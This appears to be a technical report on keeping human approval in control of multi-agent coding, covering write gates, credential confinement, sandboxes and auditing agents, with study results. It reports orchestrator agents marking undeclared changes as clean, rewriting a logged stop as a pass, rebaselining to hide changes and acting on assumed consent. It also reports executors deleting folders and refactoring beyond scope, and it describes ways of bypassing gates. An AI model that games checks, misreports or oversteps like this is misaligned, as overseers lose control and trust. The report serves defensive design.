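| Source of the undeclared change | Flagged checks | Rounds stopped by the check |
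|---|---|---|
| Cloud-sync program | 6 | 3 |
| Orchestrator, acting outside any task | 3 | 0 |
| Verification command that rebuilt files | 1 | 0 |
| Executor | 1 | 1 |

The executor mostly kept to its files. Its one undeclared change was some cache files left in the folder by a syntax check it had run on its own initiative. The check for undeclared changes caught them.

The executor did break other rules. It deleted temporary folders without the required confirmation and refactored code that nobody had asked it to change. A list of files can't catch unrequested refactoring in a file on the list. The executor also wrote scratch files outside the folder, where the check couldn't detect them.

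The orchestrator was the weak point, because it ran the check, recorded the result and decided what to do about it. When it continued despite a flagged change, it usually wrote down a reason. But it also recorded some undeclared changes as clean, tried to rewrite one logged stop as a pass, and deleted files it was supposed to leave alone. At least three times it took a new baseline inventory that already included changes made outside any task, so later checks did not flag those changes.

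The orchestrator was also too quick to assume consent. When it asked the authors whether to replace a chapter's figures, it took their vague answer as a yes and added four tasks to the approved list. The auditor reported that nobody had approved them. The orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes, without asking the authors. They objected once the figures had changed, and the orchestrator had to reverse the work.

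The two roles probably differed partly because of the rules they had to follow. The executor had a short list of files. The orchestrator had to judge whether a rule applied while also being responsible for finishing the work, which stopping made harder.

The accountable person can also break the single-writer rule. In at least two of the three cases that came from the orchestrator, it was acting on a request the authors made during the round, which the workflow had no procedure for. During one book revision, the authors also edited a chapter online while a task was working on it. If the person fixes a typo in auth/reset.py while the executor is working on it, the file has two writers. The rule has to cover the person's own edits, which can wait or go through a task. The deliverable is also safer outside any folder that a cloud service synchronises.

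Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary software do the check by comparing the files' contents and imposing a stop that no model can override. They also suggest letting the person add an approved task mid-round, but they haven't tested either idea. Their study had no control condition, such as the same work without a file list, so it can't show how much the list or the check prevented. It also relies on logs that the orchestrator wrote, about a workflow that Abdo and Brom designed and used themselves. There was only one stray change, which is consistent with what Qu and colleagues found when the prompt stated the scope, but the study can't confirm that stating the scope kept the number low.

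### One writer or many

Ten months after arguing against multi-agent systems, Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that some now work well at Cognition. In these systems, "writes stay single-threaded" while other agents review the code or give advice. For bigger jobs, a manager agent splits the work among child agents, which brings back some earlier problems, such as managers treating child agents as if they had information they were never given. Yan considers large unstructured groups of agents mostly a distraction. The essay draws on experience with Cognition's own product and includes no measurements comparing one writer with several.

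Nikolaev instead lets several agents write but makes each declare its changes first. An agent submits a change intent that names the exact version it starts from, the files or parts of files it will change and what it depends on. It can also list changes it might need later. An ordinary program compares the intents, lets compatible work run in parallel and makes the rest wait. Nikolaev's first trial used only six pairs of features and was meant to show that the mechanism ran.

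In a second *Claim Plane* paper from August, Nikolaev (2026) tested it properly on 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, a benchmark in which two agents add different features to the same code. Nikolaev ran each pair three times under each of four arrangements, for 360 runs in all. A run succeeded only if both features worked and the combined code passed its tests.

| Arrangement | Successful runs | Runs in which one agent had to wait |
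|---|---|---|
| Parallel, with no coordination | 23.3% | 0% |
| Always one after the other | 50.0% | 100% |
| Declared intents, everything reserved at the start | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| Declared intents, possible changes reserved only when needed | 22.2% | 40.0% |

Reserving everything at the start matched the success of taking turns mainly because it had the same effect. Even when the benchmark labelled the two features compatible, one agent had to wait in 93.3% of runs. The more flexible version let more agents work in parallel, but it ended 46 of its 90 runs when an agent tried to make an undeclared edit. In 45 of those 46 cases, the agent had declared the file but not the right lines. This suggests that listing whole files in a scope declaration is more practical than listing lines, and with only one writer, doing so does not reduce parallel work.

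Taking turns took an estimated 181 seconds per pair, against 134 in parallel, which is about a third longer, but it succeeded more than twice as often. The evidence is limited, since the 30 pairs come from only seven underlying tasks in three Python projects and a small, cheap model wrote the code. The 26.7-point gain from reserving everything at the start has a confidence interval from 9.6 to 60.0 points.

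Cursor, by contrast, let many agents write code. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes agents that coordinated through a shared file, with locks so that only one could update it at a time. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. Cursor then had planner agents create tasks for worker agents. Hundreds of workers pushed to one branch and wrote more than a million lines of a web browser in about a week.

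Lin's later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains what this speed required. Each worker had its own copy of the repository, and the system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Cursor removed the integrator, an agent that all changes had to pass through, because it had become a bottleneck. It also stopped requiring every commit to be correct, because under that rule one small error could stall the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix the error and got in each other's way. Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommends a final clean-up before release.

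Cursor has since reported a peak of about 1,000 commits a second, on a version control system it built for the purpose. The conflicting decisions that Yan described recurred at a larger scale, and two planners, unaware of each other, sometimes built the same idea in different places and different ways. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Cursor responded by having agents record their decisions in shared design documents and linking the code to them.

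These experiments show that many writers can produce a lot of working code, but not that the method suits login code. Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected it to have flaws, and browsers have published standards to test against. Yan similarly argues that such demonstrations have simple, checkable goals that most real software lacks. At 1,000 commits an hour, a change arrives every 3.6 seconds, too fast for an accountable person to decide on each one. A small, steady rate of errors is tolerable in an experimental browser, but one such error in auth/reset.py could let a stranger into someone's account.

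Consort allows a middle course. Hartman describes running several attempts at the same work at once, each with its own worktree and database branch, and keeping the one that best satisfies the tests. Several writers would change working files, but only one change would go forward for approval. A person could do this with the reset link, though changing one number is probably too small a task to need it.

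## The write gate: checking approval before a change is made

With a single writer, it is clear who may edit auth/reset.py, but the executor could still start before the accountable person has approved anything. The write gate is the program that checks the approval first. In the password-reset example, it checks the approved plan before the executor edits its working files and the finished change before anything merges into the shared branch.

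### Why a log entry is not permission

A program that reads "Reset link change: approved" in the decision log can't tell which version of the plan the person read, whether the auditor had finished by then or which rules applied. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guarded Commits* that a log describes past events, whereas a gate needs a record it can compare with the action about to happen. They write that in most systems the approval is a click in an interface or an entry in an audit trail, and no program checks it when the action runs.

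A write gate mattered less before agents, because the person who approved a merge on GitHub usually carried it out under their own login. Now an agent's process may hold the merge credential while the person is still reading the diff. If the agent merges before the person approves, GitHub accepts the merge because the credential is valid.

That is why, in the password-reset example, only the program that acts on the person's approval holds the merge token. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this "credential confinement". Somebody who took control of the agent could stop a merge but couldn't force one through. The gate can be given a short-lived token that works for one particular change. A network rule can also keep the agent away from the address where merges happen, so that its requests have to go through the gate, or a sandbox can hide the credential from the agent's tools. Bindschaedler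 and colleagues warn that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with the user's credentials in reach, so a gate set up beside them is easy to bypass.

An executor instructed to call a check_approval function before merging can still skip the call, however strict the function is. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls such a check voluntary, as opposed to an enforced check that every action must pass through.

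Companies already confine credentials in this way. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run agents inside GitHub's automation service, the agent can read the repository but holds no secrets. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), to open a pull request, the agent puts a request in a buffer. After the agent exits, ordinary programs discard types of request the workflow doesn't permit, limit the number of requests, for example to three pull requests per run, and remove any secrets. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires a separate job to hold the write permission, and requests may reach that job only as stored files. The web version of Claude Code similarly keeps the real credential away from the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy outside the sandbox that checks each push, for example that it goes only to the configured branch,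 and then attaches the credential.

These checks cover the kind, number and destination of writes, but not whether a person approved a particular write. GitHub argues in its specification that manual approval gates create bottlenecks that defeat the purpose of automation. That argument seems reasonable for opening a pull request that somebody will read later, but before a change to login code merges, the gate also needs to check what the person decided.

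### The guarded-commit contract

Bindschaedler and colleagues set out what the gate should check as a contract with four conditions. They state it in prose, but it amounts to a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of a proposed action *a*:

Commit(a) ⇔ Path(a) ∧ Rules(a) ∧ Match(a) ∧ Source(a)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so one false condition is enough to block the action.

Path is true if the steps taken include the approval that this action requires. Before work starts, a validator checks every possible route to the action and notes which approval each one must pass. The software that runs the steps then records the route taken, and the language model never supplies it. For the reset link, the route is design, audit, approval, edit, tests, merge. If an orchestrator treated the job as a small fix and sent it down a quicker route meant for documentation, an approval given on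 that route wouldn't count for a change under auth/.

The Rules condition is true if the decision was made under the rules in force when the run started. The gate fixes the version of the rules and its view of the ledger at that point. If somebody loosens the rules for auth/ while the executor is working, the looser rules don't apply to the change already under way. The same must hold for stricter rules, so a person who tightens them would have to cancel and restart any unfinished run for the new rules to apply to it.

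Match is true if the digest of the change about to be made equals the digest in the approval record. People often approve a change with a correction. The record then holds digests of the original, the correction and the corrected version, and only the corrected version can go ahead.

Without this condition, an approval for one action can be used to permit another. Kaptein and colleagues give an example of a rule that blocks an external action by a high-risk agent if no human approval appears among its earlier steps. Read literally, the rule would let an agent merge a change to auth/reset.py because the person had earlier approved something else.

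Source is true if the decision came from somewhere the rules accept, usually a person deciding at the time. The contract also has tests for a decision reused from an equivalent earlier case, which can save the person a review, and for automatic rules that the policy permits.

On top of these conditions, the gate may use each decision only once per run.

The evidence so far covers only parts of the contract. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran their validator on 999 artificial plans. In some, an approval step was missing, of the wrong kind, or present on only some branches. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one, which supports the path condition. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions in code review, translation and writing. The public data did not prove who the reviewers were, and no experiment tested the gate against an agent trying to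 bypass it.

They also compare the contract with existing tools. GitHub's branch protection ties an approval to the diff but not to the rules in force, the evidence the reviewer saw or the route taken. Permission prompts in Claude Code and Cursor can stop a command, but they leave no record that a later check could use. Even a gate that enforces every condition shows only that a decision covered the action, not that the decision was good.

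### One changed byte

The person has approved the revised plan for the reset link, and the harness has filed this record. The digests here are invented and shortened.

```
Approval record 18
  Decision      approve
  Decided by    the accountable person
  Covers        task 1 of 1, password-reset links
  Digest        c41f...9a
  Rules         version 6
  Steps so far  design, audit, revised design, approval
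  Valid until   18:00 today
  Used          no
```

Suppose `timedelta(hours=1)` in the plan becomes `timedelta(hours=7)` before the executor starts. The cause could be a slip in an editor, a sync program restoring an old draft or an agent that judged 1 hour too harsh on customers. The file has the same name and length, and the log still shows the person's approval. The gate recomputes the digest and gets e08b...52, which doesn't match the approved one, so it rejects the plan and sends it back to the person.

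The gate would block this change even if the byte were a comma in a comment, because it doesn't check whether 7 hours is dangerous. Blocking harmless changes is sometimes annoying, but it means the gate doesn't need to understand the plan and an agent has no judgment to dispute.

The digest has to cover the contents that will run. The first version of the gate in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) compared only the digest of the request, so an agent could get a request approved, swap the file it referred to and run the new contents. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists 17 security advisories showing that three agent products on the market sometimes executed something other than what the user approved. The reported flaws have all since been fixed.

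In the password-reset example, this means the plan's approval can't also cover the merge, because the plan doesn't specify every byte the executor writes, such as the wording of the two new tests. Approving the plan lets the executor edit two files in its own copy. The person then reads the finished diff and approves one commit, whose ID serves as the digest. If the executor adds another commit afterwards, that commit has a different ID, so the approval doesn't cover it.

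The write gate also has to cover the screen where the person clicks to approve. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design decision for an agent extension to the TYPO3 website software, describes a fault in which one of two approval screens sent no digest with the click. Somebody could use that screen to approve an action it had never displayed. Under the new design, every decision carries the digest of what the person was shown, and the software treats a missing digest like a wrong one.

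### Using an approval once, while it is still good

Matching digests don't stop an agent from using an approval twice. Suppose the person approves putting the 1-hour version into production, then restores the old version after support requests pile up. If the approval still works, an agent that thinks the job wasn't done could put the 1-hour version back. Every digest would match because the approved version hasn't changed.

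A single-use approval prevents this. In *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), the approval is a signed pass for one exact action, with an expiry time and a unique number called a nonce. The gate marks the nonce as used before it allows the action. In *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for agent permissions, an approval covers one call with exact arguments, and a call that fails still uses it up. Jing added single use after tests showed that approvals could be replayed, and the share of misused approvals that the system blocked rose from 77.8% to 100%.

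Two programs might present the same approval at the same moment, so the gate has to check that it is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Wang does both in a single database transaction, which either completes or changes nothing, and writes the receipt in the same transaction. This works only if every gate uses the same database, because two gates with separate databases could each accept a copy of the same approval. That shouldn't be a problem for a developer with one machine, but it could be for a team with a gate in each of two data centres.

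Timing is also easy to get wrong. Wang's gate originally read the clock before waiting its turn for the database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still look valid. The corrected gate reads the clock after the wait.

The person may also withdraw an approval before anyone has used it, for instance on learning that the mail server is running an hour behind. None of the four guarded-commit conditions covers this. Santos-Grueiro's proposal, commit-time authorization, requires the approval to still be in force when the change takes effect, however recently the agent checked it.

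Santos-Grueiro had coding agents fix two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then test, commit and publish the fix. In some runs, the person's side withdrew approval for production without notice after the agent had read it. When the publishing service checked only that the files were as expected, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to production in all 12 of their runs, with code that passed its tests. When the service checked the approval at the moment of publishing, none of the 12 runs reached production. This is unsurprising, since the service enforced the rule being measured. In 11 of the 12 runs, the agents instead published to a test server, for which they had separate approval, as their release instructions allowed. The work can therefore still be used after a refusal if the instructions give a permitted alternative.

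Santos-Grueiro also points out that a gate can let through an unapproved change if it checks each condition separately. Suppose the person approved the first plan for the reset link, then approved the revised plan, then withdrew the second approval but forgot to withdraw the first. The gate would find a live approval (the first) and an approval that matches the current plan (the second), so both checks would pass even though the current plan no longer has a live approval. To prevent this, the gate must require a single approval that meets all the conditions.

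Put together, the gate in front of the shared branch could work like this:

```
merge_gate(commit):
    wait for sole use of the approval database
    r = the approval record for this commit
    if r is missing or unreadable:                      refuse
    if r is used, expired or withdrawn:                 refuse
    if r was made under other rules than the run's:     refuse
    if the steps taken miss a required approval:        refuse
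    if r relies on an earlier decision that is invalid: refuse
    if the commit's ID differs from r's digest:         refuse
    mark r as used and write a receipt, as one transaction
    if that transaction fails:                          refuse
    merge, using the gate's own credential
```

The gate marks the approval as used before the change is merged. If the merge came first, a crash between the two steps would leave the change merged and the approval still usable.

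The checks take very little time. Santos-Grueiro's gate added less than a millisecond on average to a write that took about 50 milliseconds. Wang measured a longer delay, because some approvals had to come from a separate service. When the pass was ready in advance, 95% of the final checks took less than about 11 milliseconds. When the program had to request the pass at that point, the equivalent figure was 25 to 334 milliseconds. But preparing passes early made the whole job longer on average, because each pass sat waiting, and it also leaves more time for something to change before the pass is used. With the reset link, the person spends minutes reading the diff, which is far longer than any of these delays.

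### Allow, ask or deny

Nobody could approve every command an agent runs, so a gate also has to separate actions that need a person's approval from those that don't. Jing's gate returns one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | What happens | In the password-reset example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action runs without a person | Reading auth/reset.py, or running its tests |
| Ask | The action waits for a person's answer | Merging the finished change |
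| Deny | The gate refuses, unless someone explicitly overrides it | Editing auth/login.py |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking deny rules first, then allow rules, and sending any action that neither covers to the person, including actions nobody thought of when writing the rules. Deny rules always win, so if one rule allows edits anywhere in the project and another denies edits to auth/login.py, the agent cannot edit that file. The framework also suggests sorting actions by how easily someone could undo them and how much damage they could do. If the person is asked too often, they start approving by reflex, but if they are asked too rarely, something irreversible gets through. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification instead uses the verdicts allow, warn, deny and escalate.

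In Jing's system, the gate denies a request if nobody answers within a fixed time, and the record attributes the refusal to no one. If silence counted as approval, an agent could ask for permission and go ahead while the accountable person was asleep. Naming that person in the record would show a decision they never made. A vague answer, like the one that Abdo and Brom's orchestrator took as a yes, should also count as a refusal.

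An "ask" protects nothing if the agent can approve its own request. Jing's headline results count every "ask" as though the agent had done so, which is the cautious assumption for an agent working unattended.

### When the gate, the record or the outside system fails

The gate can fail because a rule contains a typing error or a service it depends on doesn't answer. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026) requires one of the company's rule engines to deny the action whenever an unexpected error occurs, and no setting can change that. Otherwise an attacker could get past every rule by causing an error. The drawback is that a faulty rule blocks legitimate work until someone repairs it. Microsoft accepts this because people notice a wrongful refusal at once but may miss a wrongful permission.

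A gate that turns errors into denials can hide bugs. One of the four bugs that Jing found made two kinds of request fail every time, and the gate denied them all. This made the system look stricter, and the overall results didn't reveal the bug. Microsoft's design partly addresses this by marking such denials as errors in the log and storing the details, but someone still has to read them. Jing's system also didn't always refuse requests when something was broken. It failed safely in 28 of 32 tests (87.5%) with deliberately damaged parts.

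A write gate needs a rule for what happens when an approval can't be saved. The TYPO3 extension used to log a warning and carry on, so a destructive action could run with no record of who had approved it. Under the new rule, if the approval can't be saved, the write doesn't start. The action goes back to waiting, and the person can decide again. Read-only actions and refusals still go through, because neither changes anything that would need explaining later.

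The hardest failures involve a system outside the gate's control. Suppose the gate marks a merge approval as used, sends the merge to GitHub and loses its connection before a response arrives. No transaction can cover both the gate's database and GitHub's, so the ledger shows that the gate gave permission but not whether the merge happened. Wang therefore distinguishes between someone approving an action, the gate releasing it and the action taking effect.

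If the gate can't tell whether an approved action went through, trying again might repeat the action, and giving up might mean it never happens. For a merge, the gate can check whether the commit is on the shared branch. An email or a payment is harder to check. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the gate retry with an idempotency key, a code derived from the approval record that lets the receiving system ignore repeats. This only works if that system supports such keys. If the action happened but its record is missing, they block further actions on the same target or ask for a fresh review.

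*Agenra* is stricter. A failed call uses up its approval, so a second attempt needs a new one. Wang's gate also refuses a second attempt after a crash, and a separate recovery step has to finish the job from the saved request. Wang showed this working only within the five minutes that a pass was valid. For the reset link, the strict version seems best, since asking the person again takes a few seconds. A system that sends thousands of messages an hour would need the retries.

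### How much a gate stopped in one test

Jing, an independent researcher, has the most detailed measurements of this kind of gate. The system has four roles: a planner proposes actions, a policy gate rules on them, an executor checks the approval again before running what the gate permits, and an auditor reviews the ledger on a schedule. Jing's auditor checks work after it is done, unlike the one in the password-reset example. An agent can send the gate either an ordinary command or a structured request, which gives full file paths and an operation from a fixed list. With a structured request, the gate doesn't have to interpret a command's text.

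Jing froze the benchmark's 313 cases before testing any version. The cases are 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 dangerous actions disguised to get past the rules, 31 attempts to alter or misuse an approval, and 32 cases with a broken component. Jing ran them on eight variants of the system. The table shows five of these variants, and its middle column covers only the 117 disguised actions that could have run.

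| Arrangement | Disguised harmful actions let through | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% (115) | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% (51) | 0% |
| Full system | 30.8% (36) | 0% |
| Full system, with a second digest check just before running | 30.8% (36) | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% (9) | 11.1% (6 of 54) |

The executor computes the file's digest a second time immediately before running it, which catches changes made after the gate's own check. This second check did not help against the disguised actions, but it raised the share of changes made after approval that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. In a live trial with a decoy file, two of seven such attempts deleted the decoy before Jing fixed the check, and none ran afterwards. These results are the benchmark's most direct evidence for tying approvals to digests.

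The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 disguised actions that the rest of the system had let through. A gate that reads commands has to recognise a forbidden action from its description, and people can describe the same action in many ways. The sandbox blocks the write itself, so the description doesn't matter. Because Jing added the sandbox last, the table doesn't show how much it would have stopped alone. A separate trial of 88 disguised actions on the real sandbox comes closer to measuring that. In it, 45 actions went through when Jing switched the sandbox off and failed when it was on, and none did the reverse.

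All six wrongful refusals in the last row occurred because the gate and the sandbox allowed different folders. The gate allowed work in the project folder and a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed less, so the operating system blocked actions the gate had approved. The gate itself refused no ordinary task. A project could probably prevent most of these refusals by generating both lists of allowed folders from one scope declaration. With only 54 ordinary tasks, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

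Jing also tested the simplest alternative, telling the model to ask before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each received that instruction and judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations, though this figure counts a request for confirmation as permission, which makes it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but about a third of its answers across all the cases were requests for confirmation, as instructed. A person answering such requests would have stopped some of the dangerous operations. The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone relying on instructions. Depending on the model, all five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable.

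The instructed models were more convenient than the gate, blocking at most 1 of 30 ordinary tasks, but they let through 90% to 100% of the disguised actions. Jing tested them on a smaller sample than it used for the gate, so the comparison shows the direction of the difference more reliably than its size.

The 7.7% carries over to other projects only to a limited extent, partly because it comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 suitable cases on the real sandbox, 5 got through, or 7.6%. The two rates are close, but the simulation had predicted that different cases would get through, and its rate on the same 66 cases was 3.0%. One of the five real cases was a genuine escape, a deletion outside the project folder that the sandbox should have stopped.

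One person wrote the rules, the disguised actions and the gate, and ran everything on one Windows machine. Someone else's attacks might get past the gate more often, and another operating system's sandbox might work better or worse. Jing assumed a hostile agent, whereas most coding agents overstep because they are trying too hard to complete a task, so ordinary use should produce fewer attempts to get past the gate. No person answered the gate's questions, so the tests did not measure how often someone would approve a harmful request that sounds reasonable. Jing also left out agents that work together against the gate, which matters to a developer whose designer, auditor and executor agents all read the same files.

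## What the auditing agent catches and misses

The write gate can confirm that the accountable person approved the plan for the reset link, but not that the plan is sound. The auditor's job is to find faults in the plan. The person reads the auditor's report before deciding, so a bad audit can make them too confident.

### One audit, step by step

In Abdo and Brom's procedure, a new auditor session starts once the designer finishes the first version of the plan. Given only the plan's path and stage, it opens the plan, its template, the specification it came from and the record of past decisions.

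The auditing agent checks each stage against a fixed list of defects for that stage. The list for plans includes a step with no check, steps in an impossible order and a requirement that no step covers. The list for specifications includes a technical claim without proof and a test that depends on someone's opinion. A fixed list keeps the auditor away from matters of taste, though the auditor may miss a defect that isn't listed. Abdo and Brom cite a 1995 experiment on inspecting requirements, in which reviewers who looked for specific kinds of defect found more faults than those who used generic checklists.

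Each finding names an item on the list and has one of three severities: blocking, serious or observation. For the first plan, the report might look like this:

```
Audit report: plan for password-reset links, version 1

1. BLOCKING: leaves a decision to the executor
   Where     Step 1, change the lifetime from 24 hours to 1 hour
   Problem   Some links will already be in people's mailboxes when
             the change goes live. The plan doesn't state whether
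             they keep their 24 hours.
   Evidence  link_is_valid() works out a link's age at the click, so
             the new limit would apply to old links. The planned test
             uses only a new link and would pass either way.
   Needs     A decision from the accountable person

2. OBSERVATION: boundary not stated
   Where     Step 2, the test at 61 minutes
   Problem   A link's status at exactly 60 minutes is undefined.
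   Needs     One sentence from the designer
```

In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the designer, the agent that wrote the document, fixes the blocking findings, then hands the document to the person with the other findings. It isn't supposed to ask for a second audit. This works for a missing check, which has an obvious remedy, but it works badly for the old links, because both answers are defensible and the designer would be making the person's decision. The sample report therefore has a line for who must settle each finding. The person should also see the blocking findings that the designer has already fixed, or they will never hear about the worst problems.

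### What the number of findings can't show

Abdo and Brom recovered 111 audit reports on 20 documents from four projects. The reports contain 508 findings: 75 blocking, 163 serious and 270 observations.

| Document | Number audited | Reports | Clean reports | Blocking findings | Blocking finding in first audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision record | 4 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Specification | 4 | 37 | 0 | 35 | 4 of 4 |
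| Plan | 4 | 32 | 1 | 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Tasks | 4 | 27 | 3 | 18 | 4 of 4 |
| Execution log | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Archive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 20 | 111 | 5 | 75 | 15 of 20 |

The most common blocking findings were unproven technical claims in specifications, subjective acceptance tests and task checks that nobody could run as written. Only five reports were clean, although the auditor's instructions described a clean report as the usual result. This may be because the documents were that faulty or because an agent given a list of defects to look for tends to find some, and the counts fit both explanations.

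Two measures would help to tell them apart:

precision = real defects reported ÷ all findings reported

recall = real defects reported ÷ all defects present

Calculating precision requires someone to check which findings were real. Calculating recall also requires a full list of the defects in the documents, including those the auditor missed. Abdo and Brom acknowledge that they had neither, so this table could have come from an auditor that invented half its findings or from one that missed half the defects.

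Repeated audits also make the counts harder to interpret. In the three projects with full transcripts, the auditor ran 51 repeat audits that the workflow hadn't asked for, using about three-quarters of its tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors bill for). Thirty of these repeats followed a report with no blocking findings, and six of those thirty found a blocking problem. The documents had changed in between, so the earlier audits may have missed these problems or the revisions may have introduced them.

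Vendors' figures have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its review agents' findings as incorrect. Engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it, so the true error rate could be higher. The agents reported findings on only 31% of pull requests under 50 lines. They also caught a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication.

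### A fresh session and the author's story

Planting known errors makes recall measurable, at least for those errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) used this method to test whether an agent reviews work better in a new session than in the one that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean, including code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each item, 150 in total. The same model reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions.

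| What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 | Compared with a fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, the item only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.26) |
| New session, the item and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | No significant difference (p = 0.057) |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | Significantly worse (p = 0.004) |

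Song's data support a difference in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, only between a fresh session and a second review in the original session. They don't show that a fresh session beats a single self-review, or that the two are equal.

The first version of Song's paper claimed more, but Song later found that 92% of the findings in one run of single self-reviews appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, so the model may not have produced them. With that run included, all three comparisons would have been significant. Language also complicates the comparisons, because the fresh sessions reviewed in English and the original sessions in Korean.

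The low recall matters more to a working developer. On average, a fresh reviewer found 1.4 of the five planted errors. It caught 48% of factual errors, but only 13% of errors about the setting where people would use the work and 19% of omissions. The question about old links is an omission about the setting, so an auditor could easily miss it. The scores may be somewhat low because a program matched findings to errors by location and keywords and may have undercounted the English reviews.

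Song's fresh reviewer saw only the finished item, but an auditor checking whether a plan covers its specification must also see the specification. It doesn't need the conversation that led the designer to the plan, or anyone's assurance that an earlier problem is fixed.

The orchestrator added text to 39 of the 81 auditor prompts in Abdo and Brom's transcripts, such as summaries of earlier findings and claims that they had been fixed. In one case, it sent a repeat audit to a session that still had its earlier context. If the auditor of the reset-link plan reads "old links: resolved", it may check only that the plan mentions old links, not whether the person chose that answer. Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary software write the prompt from the path and the stage alone, but they haven't tested this.

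The author must also be unable to change the standard the auditor applies. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. An executor could therefore relax the instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing. In the password-reset example, the scope declaration prevents this because it doesn't list the instruction files.

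### A reviewer from another model family

A fresh session of the same model still has the same training. An engineer writing at Tech Trenches reported that one instance caught a serious access flaw introduced by another, but that two review agents defended a badly designed permission check until the engineer stepped in. A model from another company might have different blind spots.

In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), reviewers from two model families examined the same commit, and each found problems that the other missed. The paper warns against attributing the difference to model family, because the reviewers also had different permissions and budgets, and nobody had measured how much two runs of one model differ.

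*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares the findings of different pairs of model sessions on the same 30 items. Two fresh sessions of Claude shared about 52% of their findings, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other models found somewhat different errors, but two runs of Claude also differed a great deal.

No other model scored significantly higher than a fresh session of Claude. The best, GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 32.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 24.0%. The combination of reviewers made more difference. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), against 64 (42.7%) for two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have been the stronger reviewer. It was also one of the better mixed pairs, and others found as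 little as 44.7% of the errors.

The other models did better than Claude on documents, where GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 42.1% and Claude 24.5%. On code, Claude led with 40.7% against 37.2%. Song didn't test these differences for significance, but they are a mild reason to have another company's model audit the plan for the reset link, where a missed question would do the most harm.

A second model can also make good work worse if it is allowed to rewrite what it reviews. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 competitive programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution and submitted a final version without running any code.

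| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | $0.44 |

When GPT-5.5 rewrote Claude's solutions, it repaired three and broke 13 that had worked. Claude's reviews improved GPT-5.5's drafts a lot, but Claude alone solved slightly more problems at about half the cost. On these tasks, having the better model write the solutions worked better than adding a reviewer. The damage from rewriting also supports the rule that an auditor should report defects and leave the fixes to others.

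The most discouraging evidence comes from newer models. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong, without telling them who wrote each one. Overall, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

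This was a hard test because every wrong piece came from an agent that had submitted it as finished. Obvious mistakes should be easier to catch, but many of the errors that reach an auditor have also got past the executor's own tests.

### Advising, blocking and approving

The consequences of these error rates depend on how the auditor's report is used. The auditor can advise the person, block a change until somebody deals with its objections, or give an approval that counts toward the merge.

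| Auditor's power | If it misses a defect | If it objects to a sound change |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The person may still notice | The person can ignore the objection |
| Block | The person may still notice | Work stops until somebody answers or overrules it |
| Approve | The change may merge with no human having read it | Somebody else has to approve |

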